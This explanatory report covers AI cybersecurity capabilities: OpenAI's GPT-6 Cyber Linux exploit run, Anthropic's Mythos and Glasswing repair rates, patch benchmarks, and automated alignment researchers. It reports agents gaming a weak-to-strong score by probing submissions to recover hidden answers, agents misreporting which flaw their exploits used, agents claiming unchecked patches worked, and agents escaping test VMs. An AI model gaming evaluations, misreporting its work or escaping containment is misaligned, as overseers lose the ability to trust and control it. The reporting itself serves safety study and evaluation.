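In August, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on the ExploitGym benchmark. But the reported scores don't match that claim. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, and in November OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber's score as 32.1%.

The likely explanation is that OpenAI had moved ExploitGym to a new internal version with tighter isolation and strict monitoring, which it mentions in a footnote to the August announcement. The new version seems to produce lower scores, so the results don't show that the models got worse over the summer, or that GPT-6 Cyber gained only nine points on the June model.

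The November comparison, 48.5% against 32.1%, does appear to use one setup, and OpenAI advertises it as a 51% relative improvement. That improvement reflects two changes, because GPT-6 Cyber has newer specialised training and is built on a much stronger general model. Astra alone beat GPT-5.6-Cyber by about ten points, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber as its most advanced security model.

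Outside testing also suggests that the general model improved greatly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite".

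### Where the general model did as well or better

Specialised training lowered GPT-5.6-Cyber's score on a test of vulnerability discovery and report writing. OpenAI gave each model a software project with a known vulnerability and an open-ended instruction to look for flaws, then awarded points for finding severe flaws, proving them and writing a good report. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI thinks this is because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

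That is a real cost to defenders. An attacker has no use for a clear report, but the maintainers of a project like cURL depend on one to decide whether a problem exists. (In another internal test, which scored how severe the findings were and how accurately the model described them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol, so the weakness isn't general.)

Sol also did best on ExploitBench at the standard 300 turns, and it used fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason for longer, so a limit on turns may cut it off more often. With either limit, the general model with its outer blocks removed matched or beat the specialised one on ExploitBench, the harder of the two exploit benchmarks.

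General models have also done well in real-world security work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, a general model, and that the patch came two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays people for working exploits. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. If they withdrew because of the patch, a single fix had blocked exploits from several expert teams.

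### What GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that, according to OpenAI, Mozilla rated as high severity. They also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, repeatable tests and proposed patches.

Mozilla has confirmed the substance of this. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, said the model uncovered unknown high-severity vulnerabilities and helped Mozilla "ship fixes to millions of users". He didn't give a number, so the count of 81 rests on OpenAI's account. In *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), Bot Mutiny relays a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security notice for Firefox 159, but Bot Mutiny did not check the notice.

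Some outlets wrote that Mozilla had patched all 81 Firefox vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reported more carefully that Mozilla had released fixes for many of them. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) likewise reported on 7 November that Mozilla had begun distributing updates.

Grinstead also pointed out that several generations of leading AI models had already searched Firefox before GPT-6 Cyber examined it. This makes it less certain that defenders will eventually run out of flaws to find. The number of flaws may be finite, but the earlier searches missed 81 serious ones, and a stronger model next year may find more, whether defenders or attackers are using it.

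### The Linux run

The largest field result concerns the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, most cloud servers and a great deal else. In mid-October, OpenAI set GPT-6 Cyber, which it had not yet released, to work on the latest version. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages:

1. A first group of agents chose the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach. This left about 7% of more than 40 million lines of code.
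2. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Further agents tried to trigger each one inside an isolated virtual machine, and succeeded with 1,724 (74.7%) in 30 hours.
4. Another group tried to build exploits for the most promising flaws, on machines with the usual protections switched on. They produced 1,169 that gave an ordinary user full control, known as root access.
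5. OpenAI grouped together the exploits that used the same flaw, which left 948 distinct vulnerabilities.
6. Agents wrote a patch for each one, and human researchers check every exploit and patch before anything goes to the maintainers.

All 948 are local flaws, so an attacker needs some kind of account on the machine before using them to gain further access. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 were previously unknown.

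The run cost $1,213,430 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw, excluding the salaries of the researchers who built the system and reviewed its output. OpenAI cites two contests that have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind, and it values the whole collection at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. The upper figure is implausible, because contests pay so much only when such exploits are scarce, and the price would fall quickly if someone offered 948 of them. The cost per exploit is more meaningful, because it means a small criminal group could afford an attack tool that used to require a rare expert, if the group could get a model this good.

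The agents' reports of success were not always accurate. In an early run, they claimed 200 working exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had gained control through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. These exploits worked, but a maintainer who received such a report would have patched the wrong flaw. OpenAI then added an independent check.

OpenAI's researchers also noticed 10 exploitation techniques that were new to them and to the outside kernel specialists they consulted. If the techniques are indeed new, the model did more than repeat methods from its training data. OpenAI has withheld the details, so other specialists can't yet judge how new they are.

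GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 in the same system. Like the 51% improvement on ExploitGym, this compares an older general model with a newer specialised one, so it doesn't show how many of the extra exploits came from specialised training. A run with Astra would be more useful. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders an opportunity. The rise in exploits weakens that reassurance, and GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 55% of the flaws it reproduced.

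### How many of the Linux flaws have been repaired

Press accounts disagree badly on this. The Indian Express' headline, *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*, implies that all 948 flaws are fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats a claim from the outlet CyberScoop that the owners of the affected software had patched everything.

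OpenAI's own account, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, makes the more modest claim that OpenAI "generated patches" for 948 vulnerabilities. A generated patch is only a proposal until a maintainer accepts it. When OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after 10 days, the official kernel contained patches for 61 of the flaws, according to Help Net Security. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299. By 5 November, OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The best available figure for completed repairs is therefore 61 of 948, or about 6%, as of late October.

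OpenAI may have had little to do with even those 61 patches. If 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, the other 360 were already known, and 360 is exactly the sum of the 61 patched flaws and the 299 under public discussion. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that OpenAI classed a flaw as known when somebody else had already fixed or reported it. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* also mentions the 61 patches as a sign that not all the flaws were new.

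If this reading is correct, other people had independently found 38% of the flaws at around the same time. Such a high overlap would be worrying and would make it more urgent to repair each flaw, because honest researchers who keep finding the same flaws as each other are probably also finding the same flaws as attackers. The simple race model in the previous section assumed instead that the two sides search independently.

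The speed of repair depends on human reviewers. OpenAI's researchers review every patch before sending it to the kernel's maintainers, who then do their own review. OpenAI believes that AI-written patches can be sound when human experts guide the revisions, which is a weaker claim than saying they are already sound. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes now seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

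OpenAI advises people to assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date machine can take full control of that machine. It also expects that less capable models may soon be able to write exploits for flaws once they become public. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers wouldn't help with that, because an attacker could use another model to work from the published patch.

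### Other evidence from outside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, which Google has since fixed. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-15903 in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The fix and the listing are strong evidence for this single finding.

Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested one of OpenAI's Cyber models on a mock power plant with almost no instructions. The model worked out which machines controlled the plant and found two zero-days in software that manages its protective equipment. ENTER.CO reports that Rob T. Lee, Dragos's chief AI officer, described the result and warned that attackers now need less skill to scout a target. Dragos was working with OpenAI on the model's safeguards, so it isn't an independent source, but Lee's warning was not good publicity.

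OpenAI also used the models to test its own systems. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined vulnerabilities to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. The company used what it learned to patch software and tighten its networks. Developers rely on the same kind of isolation to contain agents during training, so an agent with this skill can help strengthen its own containment but is also better able to escape it.

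The benchmark scores and the Linux totals have no such support. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited so far. TechRadar thought that the Linux write-up read like guerrilla marketing, but that nobody should ignore the results. Both points seem fair, since OpenAI has an interest in impressive numbers, but the kernel's maintainers will eventually receive the reports and would notice if hundreds were bogus.

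### From High to Critical

OpenAI sorts its models by danger under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Two levels matter for cybersecurity. A model at the High level could help with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. With the right tools and access, a model at the Critical level can find zero-days in several well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

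The two levels differ mainly in how much the model can do alone. Both describe what a model can do without considering its safeguards, and the rating doesn't imply that every flaw the model finds is severe.

The models moved up this scale quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. In these challenges, a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The company began to prepare for models at the High level. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and by early September it had rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

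GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating probably comes from Astra, a general model that reached Critical two months before OpenAI released the Cyber version. OpenAI found that the earlier specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at some of the tasks it had trained for, but not by enough to reach Critical, so both stayed at High. The Linux run fits the description of Critical fairly well, since agents found and exploited unknown flaws in a protected system with little direction, although they began with an account on the machine.

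Restricting access to the Cyber models can therefore only partly limit misuse. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers, but it has deployed Astra broadly, and Astra has most of the same skill. For Astra's ordinary users, the main barriers to misuse are its refusals and the blocks around it. Neither would stop someone who stole the weights, which is presumably why OpenAI's measures for Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of its saved copies.

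## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: finding flaws and repairing them

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Unlike OpenAI's Cyber models, it is a general model that turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers obtained a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access.

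### Where the skill came from

At the launch, Anthropic attributed the model's security skill to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Its security researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, which they called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, is consistent with this, as it mentions no training aimed at security. It lists the training material as public web text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Anthropic then trained the model further to behave as the company intends.

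Some retellings claim more than Anthropic does. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, claims that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. But a model can learn security skills without anyone intending it to, since large collections of code contain security patches and the web has many descriptions of old attacks. The "private datasets" could also include security exercises. Anthropic's documents support the view that the model's security skills came mostly from general improvements, but they don't measure how much each source contributed.

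The account is plausible because much security work is ordinary programming. Finding the missing check in the weather server takes much the same skill as tracing a crash to its cause. An agent that can also keep working on a long task, run the program and learn from failed attempts has most of what it needs to turn the flaw into a proof of concept.

If Anthropic is right, a developer can't keep a model from learning to hack just by not training it to. Anthropic could have pledged never to train models for hacking and kept that pledge, and Mythos Preview would still have had the same abilities. A developer who wants a model without them has to remove something, for example by filtering the training data, or stop improving the model's coding. Moonshot tried filtering with its Kimi model, but the model kept most of its skill on the company's own test. A developer who stopped improving coding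 would lose much of what customers pay for.

A developer may also learn about the skill late. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version on 24 February. Testing before release then revealed the leap in security skill, which a promise about training could not have done, and Anthropic decided to restrict the release.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's competitors, who are also improving their models' coding. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, predicts that other developers will build similar products and cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gives defenders some time, and Glasswing's value depends on how much they repair before competitors catch up.

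### Finding flaws and building exploits

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Such tests catch a flaw only if they happen to supply an input that triggers it, but an agent that reads the code can work out which input would do so. Maintainers have patched both flaws.

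It's less clear that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws than rival models. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls this common belief "just not true", but his short post offers no comparison. Results on the CyberGym benchmark partly support him. Mythos Preview scored 83%, well above the 67% of Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but in June OpenAI reported 81.8% for its general model GPT-5.5. But CyberGym gives the agent a general description of the weakness, so it is a weaker test of finding flaws that nobody has described.

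The evidence that Mythos Preview moved ahead in building exploits is stronger. When Anthropic and Mozilla worked on Firefox earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from the same material. The agent receives 50 groups of crashes from Firefox 147 and must work out which ones are useful, then build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Mythos Preview succeeded far more often than either earlier model.

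Almost every successful run used the same two flaws. Anthropic repeated the test without them, and Mythos Preview still did best. Overall, it could gain control through four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain a compromised web page, so a successful run is only part of an attack on someone's browser.

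Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine these into complete attacks. An exploit primitive is a small thing an attacker can reliably make a program do, such as write a chosen value at a chosen place in memory. An attacker on the weather server might need one primitive to learn how the operating system has randomized the memory layout, and another to overwrite the record of which instruction runs next.

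Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen security benchmarks to see whether Mythos Preview was a large jump over earlier models. It concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development, which it treats as separate from finding flaws. This fits with Schneier's complaint, and it isn't reassuring, because exploit development, where Mythos Preview most clearly led, is the skill attackers need most.

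### The British network tests

Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether the model could complete a 32-step attack on a cyber range. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in April, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. With so few runs, the increase is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

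The May tests also gave better evidence of progress. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the institute as reporting that the later version completed a second range, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed it before.

These results apply to poorly defended networks. AISI stresses that it told the model to attack and gave it network access, and it describes the networks as vulnerable. Anthropic's system card describes similar outside tests on ranges with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The ranges had no active defences and little monitoring, so an agent faced no penalty for making a lot of noise. Anthropic concluded that the model could autonomously attack small company networks with weak security. In one of the outside tests, the model failed to find any new way out of a properly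 configured, fully patched sandbox.

Earlier tests lacked defenders, which limited what they could show, but AISI's December test used a well-defended network, and two OpenAI models took it over. Even a defended range, though, is a fixed exercise designed with an endpoint.

### What Glasswing found

Glasswing has produced two separate sets of findings, one from partners searching their own systems and one from Anthropic searching open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Many accounts mix the two, so the repair rates they give are meaningless.

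The partners' totals are much larger. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team judged that there were proportionally fewer false alarms than with human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

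By October, the partners had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for the period from April to July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Anthropic's open-source scanning added 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

The figure of 129,000 comes from a survey of only some of the partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic therefore considers it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That would mean about 645,000 vulnerabilities, which is a bold extrapolation because partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer, and one very large company could account for much of the total. It is safer to treat 129,000 as a minimum, provided the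 partners' verification was sound.

Anthropic says that when the model finds a flaw in open-source software, its staff or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw and judges its severity. They then check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects and estimated that 6,202 were high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical.

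One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge certificates, the files that verify a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

### How much of it anyone has repaired

Help Net Security and CNA give no number of patches to go with the partners' 129,000, so dividing anybody's patch count by that figure would produce a meaningless ratio. Anthropic does publish repairs for its open-source scanning:

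| Open-source findings | Date | Findings | Recorded fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Flaws of any severity reported to maintainers | 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Everything in Anthropic's public ledger | 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The figures in the middle row appear in a summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Alliance wrongly counts the 1,596 flaws among the partners' 10,000, and so calculates that under one percent of all the flaws found have been repaired.

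The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and is openly unimpressed by Glasswing. Its researcher Patrick Garrity calls the 217 fixes a "staggering failure". The 0.6% figure understates the repair rate, because most of the 37,966 entries are unconfirmed and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't heard about. The 217 fixes would be about 4% of the roughly 5,500 flaws that Anthropic had counted by October. That is still very low, though Anthropic had not yet reported some of those flaws either.

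In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. It had reported most of the flaws recently, and maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It was probably undercounting the patches, since maintainers don't always announce them. And the people doing the repairs were already overloaded.

The November count makes the first reason much less convincing. The 90 days had ended by the end of August for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 217 fixes were for those 1,596 flaws, only 14% would be recorded as fixed after more than five months. VulnCheck also found that the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November.

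The second reason is stronger. Garrity searched public records and found 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that he could credit to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Many of them probably have patches that Anthropic hasn't recorded. Some of the unrepaired reports may also describe flaws that don't exist or don't matter, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports by May without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. The repair rate for real flaws is therefore probably higher than the ledger shows, but it would be high only if the ledger were missing most of the repairs.

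Garrity also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. He may be right, but the low number could also mean that patches arrived in time or that attackers had easier ways to break in.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

Anthropic wrote in May that the limit on progress used to be finding vulnerabilities and is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, but most of the flaws it had reported were still unpatched. If the average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slowest cases, and the repair time in the earlier race calculation would be a good deal longer than two weeks for a typical flaw.

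How many flaws get fixed depends a lot on who owns the code. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's software and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is many times the number of open-source fixes recorded with a stronger model over a longer period. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, likewise fixed all 271 flaws it counted in Firefox 150.

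Anthropic initially offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. The credits can also be used to write patches, but not to pay volunteers to review them. In June, Anthropic announced that it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed.

In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a broader effort called the Cyber Mission and wrote that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet sufficiently reduced the risk. It also launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular scans and proposes patches.

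### What the reports look like to a maintainer

OSS Scanner sends findings to maintainers with less human checking first, and the early results from cURL are poor. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) states that cURL had received 45 reports by November. Of the 34 reports that cURL had published, its maintainers had confirmed 6 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, rejected 19, and not yet decided on the other 9.

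Six confirmations in 25 decisions is 24%, far below the 90.6% that Anthropic's reviewers found in May. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers checked only findings the model had rated high or critical, and maintainers may set a higher bar for what counts as a vulnerability. The curl code has also been closely inspected for years, so it may have few serious flaws left to find. The 11 unpublished reports may be more likely to be valid than the published ones, since maintainers usually keep a real vulnerability confidential until they have a patch.

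Stenberg's team had found earlier in the year that about one in ten of the reports it received described a real vulnerability, so 24% is an improvement. But someone on the team still has to read every report, and a free scanner that produces three wrong reports for every right one takes up time the maintainers could have spent on repairs.

Duplicates add to this work. Anthropic's ledger listed 2 in September and about 1,670 in November. Part of this increase may come from Anthropic updating its records in batches. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. This would be good for the software's users, but it also suggests that different people with AI tools are finding the same flaws, as they seem to have done with Linux.

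### Systems that earn credit for repairs

In all of this work, people looked for flaws first and dealt with repairs afterwards. Another approach is to give an AI system credit only when it produces a working patch. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025, scored systems on repairs as well as discoveries. The systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61%, so they patched about four in five of the flaws they found. Google has built an agent called CodeMender for the same kind of work.

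Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, turned the whole job into a benchmark. They collected 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects, all of which the real maintainers had already fixed. In the harder version of the task, the agent receives a project's code and nothing about the flaw. It then has to pass three checks:

1. It produces an input that crashes the program.
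2. It writes a patch, after which the same input no longer causes the crash.
3. The patched program still passes the tests that its own developers wrote.

Without the third check, an agent could "repair" the weather server by making it refuse all messages. In the easier version, the agent gets the crashing input and a log of the crash, and only has to write the patch. Each attempt normally had a limit of 90 minutes and $10.

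| Model | Repairs a flaw when given the crash | Finds and repairs a flaw unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is discovery, the opposite of what Anthropic found in practice. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. AI models have become good at writing patches, but writing them was never the slowest part of a repair. The benchmark counts a patch as soon as it passes the automated checks, whereas in Glasswing a maintainer has to believe the report, read the patch, accept responsibility for it and release a new version.

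The benchmark also shows why maintainers still need to review patches written by agents. Shi and colleagues found that a small share of successful patches were shallow. These patches added a check where the program crashed but left the underlying mistake in place, so an attacker might still reach it by another path. Some agents that failed also claimed, without checking, that their patches worked. The researchers recommend treating agents' patches as candidates for review.

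The software around the model affected the results considerably. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same limits found and repaired flaws in 10.6% of tasks when they ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in 5.4% when they ran in OpenHands, an alternative. OpenHands tended to load whole files into the model's limited working memory, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. Security teams therefore need suitable software as well as a strong model. Anthropic has begun to give qualifying customers the software that Glasswing partners used to map code, divide up the search and sort the findings.

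CyberGym-E2E covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, which are easy to score because they cause crashes. A flaw that lets one customer read another's bank statements causes no crash, and repairing it may require knowing who is supposed to see what. The scores may therefore overstate how well agents can repair software in general. The models in the table are also either older than Mythos Preview or in a lower class.

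### Whether rewarding patches makes a tool less useful to attackers

A developer could also use the same checks as a training signal, reinforcing whatever leads an agent to a working patch. Whether this would produce a tool for defenders depends largely on which version of the task the developer chooses.

An agent given only the code gets credit for a patch only after it has found a flaw and crashed the program. Training it on this task would make it better at both finding flaws and repairing them, and an attacker could skip the repair. When the newest models in the benchmark succeed at a repair, they have already done nearly all of an attacker's work. GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of tasks and went on to complete a repair in 65.9%, so it almost never failed to patch a flaw once it had caused a crash.

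Training on the easier version, where the agent receives the crash, would give less practice at finding flaws, but it would still teach the agent to work backwards from a crash to its cause, which is also the first thing an attacker does with a crash. Among the older models in the benchmark, GPT-5.2-Codex was the best at causing crashes and the worst at patching, while Opus 4.5 was the best at patching but caused fewer crashes. This hints that a model can be good at one skill without being good at the other, though even that is uncertain because more than half of Opus 4.5's attempts ran out of money before they finished.

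Neither version rewards the agent for gaining control of a machine. That is an advantage over attack training, since Mythos Preview made its clearest advance in building exploits, and OpenAI's specialised training helped most there in June. But Anthropic says it never specifically trained Mythos Preview to build exploits. If general improvements in coding were enough to produce that skill, training a model to write better patches could also make it better at exploits. This is close to Schneier's reason for doubting that a purely defensive model is possible.

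To help settle this, a developer could train one copy of a model to write patches and another to build exploits, then compare both with the original on a test such as ExploitGym. If the patch-trained copy was no better at building exploits than the original, rewarding repairs would be an easy way to help defenders without helping attackers much. If it improved nearly as much as the exploit-trained copy, the choice of reward would offer little protection, and the developer would have to rely on controlling who can use the model and what the agent around it can do.

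## Claude as an automated alignment researcher

A developer can reward an agent for working patches because a computer can check them. A computer can also check the results of some safety research. If a benchmark measures how often a model lies, an agent can try a training method, read the new score and try something else. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates experiments in this way to find out how to make models behave as intended. Anthropic and members of its Fellows Program published three studies of such agents in 2026.

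This skill could be misused, because an agent that can raise a model's honesty score by trial and error may also be able to raise other scores, including one for hacking or for deceiving people.

### A3, an early version

In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described the smallest of the three systems. The system starts from a single example of bad behaviour, such as a model dropping a correct answer because the user objected. One agent guesses what triggered the behaviour and writes new requests that should trigger it again. For each harmful request, it also writes a similar but harmless one, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. A second agent fine-tunes the model on these examples mixed with ordinary training data, and adjusts the mix after each attempt.

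On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, A3 cut sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 68% to 42% on an outside benchmark, while scores on two capability tests barely changed. On Llama 3.1, sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points. That model lost its general skills so easily that the agent devoted 85% of the training mix to preserving them.

A3 mostly searched for good examples and settings for one standard training method. The agents in the next two studies could also choose the method.

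### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study this problem by having a weak model teach a strong one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April) used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and a newer one with four billion as the student. For each pair of chat replies, the teacher marked the one it thought people preferred, often wrongly, and the student trained on those labels.

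A student that copies its teacher faithfully ends up no better than the teacher. But the student already knows a good deal that the teacher doesn't, and a good training method would use the flawed labels to bring that knowledge out. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well this works:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 25%. A PGR of 97% would mean an accuracy of 79.4%, close to the 80% it would reach with correct labels.

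Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents shared a forum and a store of code. They sent their students' predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned only a score.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 23%. The agents reached 97% in another five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

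The agents did well, but they were free to invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents also worked for much longer. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

One agent used the student's internal activity to see which examples the student treated as similar. If an example's label differed from those of similar examples, the teacher had probably got it wrong. The agent trained the student on only the half of the examples that looked most trustworthy and reached a PGR of 75%.

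Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. Imposing a fixed workflow also reduced their progress. When the agents chose their own workflow, they tested ideas with small experiments before committing to a full training run.

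### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces, but the agents found other ways to get them:

- On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer every time.
- On coding problems, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the program against tests.
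- Agents trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents changed the prediction for one test item, left the rest alone, and watched whether the score rose. This revealed the correct answer for that item.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Patching the environment led to new tricks, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was severe, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, and they took the headline result from the chat task because that task was harder to game.

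Even an honest agent would probably have ended up with an inflated score, because the best of hundreds of attempts at the same test will owe some of its score to luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively made their test set part of the development process.

The methods' results on other tasks therefore matter more. The best method recovered 94% on maths and 47% on coding, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. Another recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on coding.

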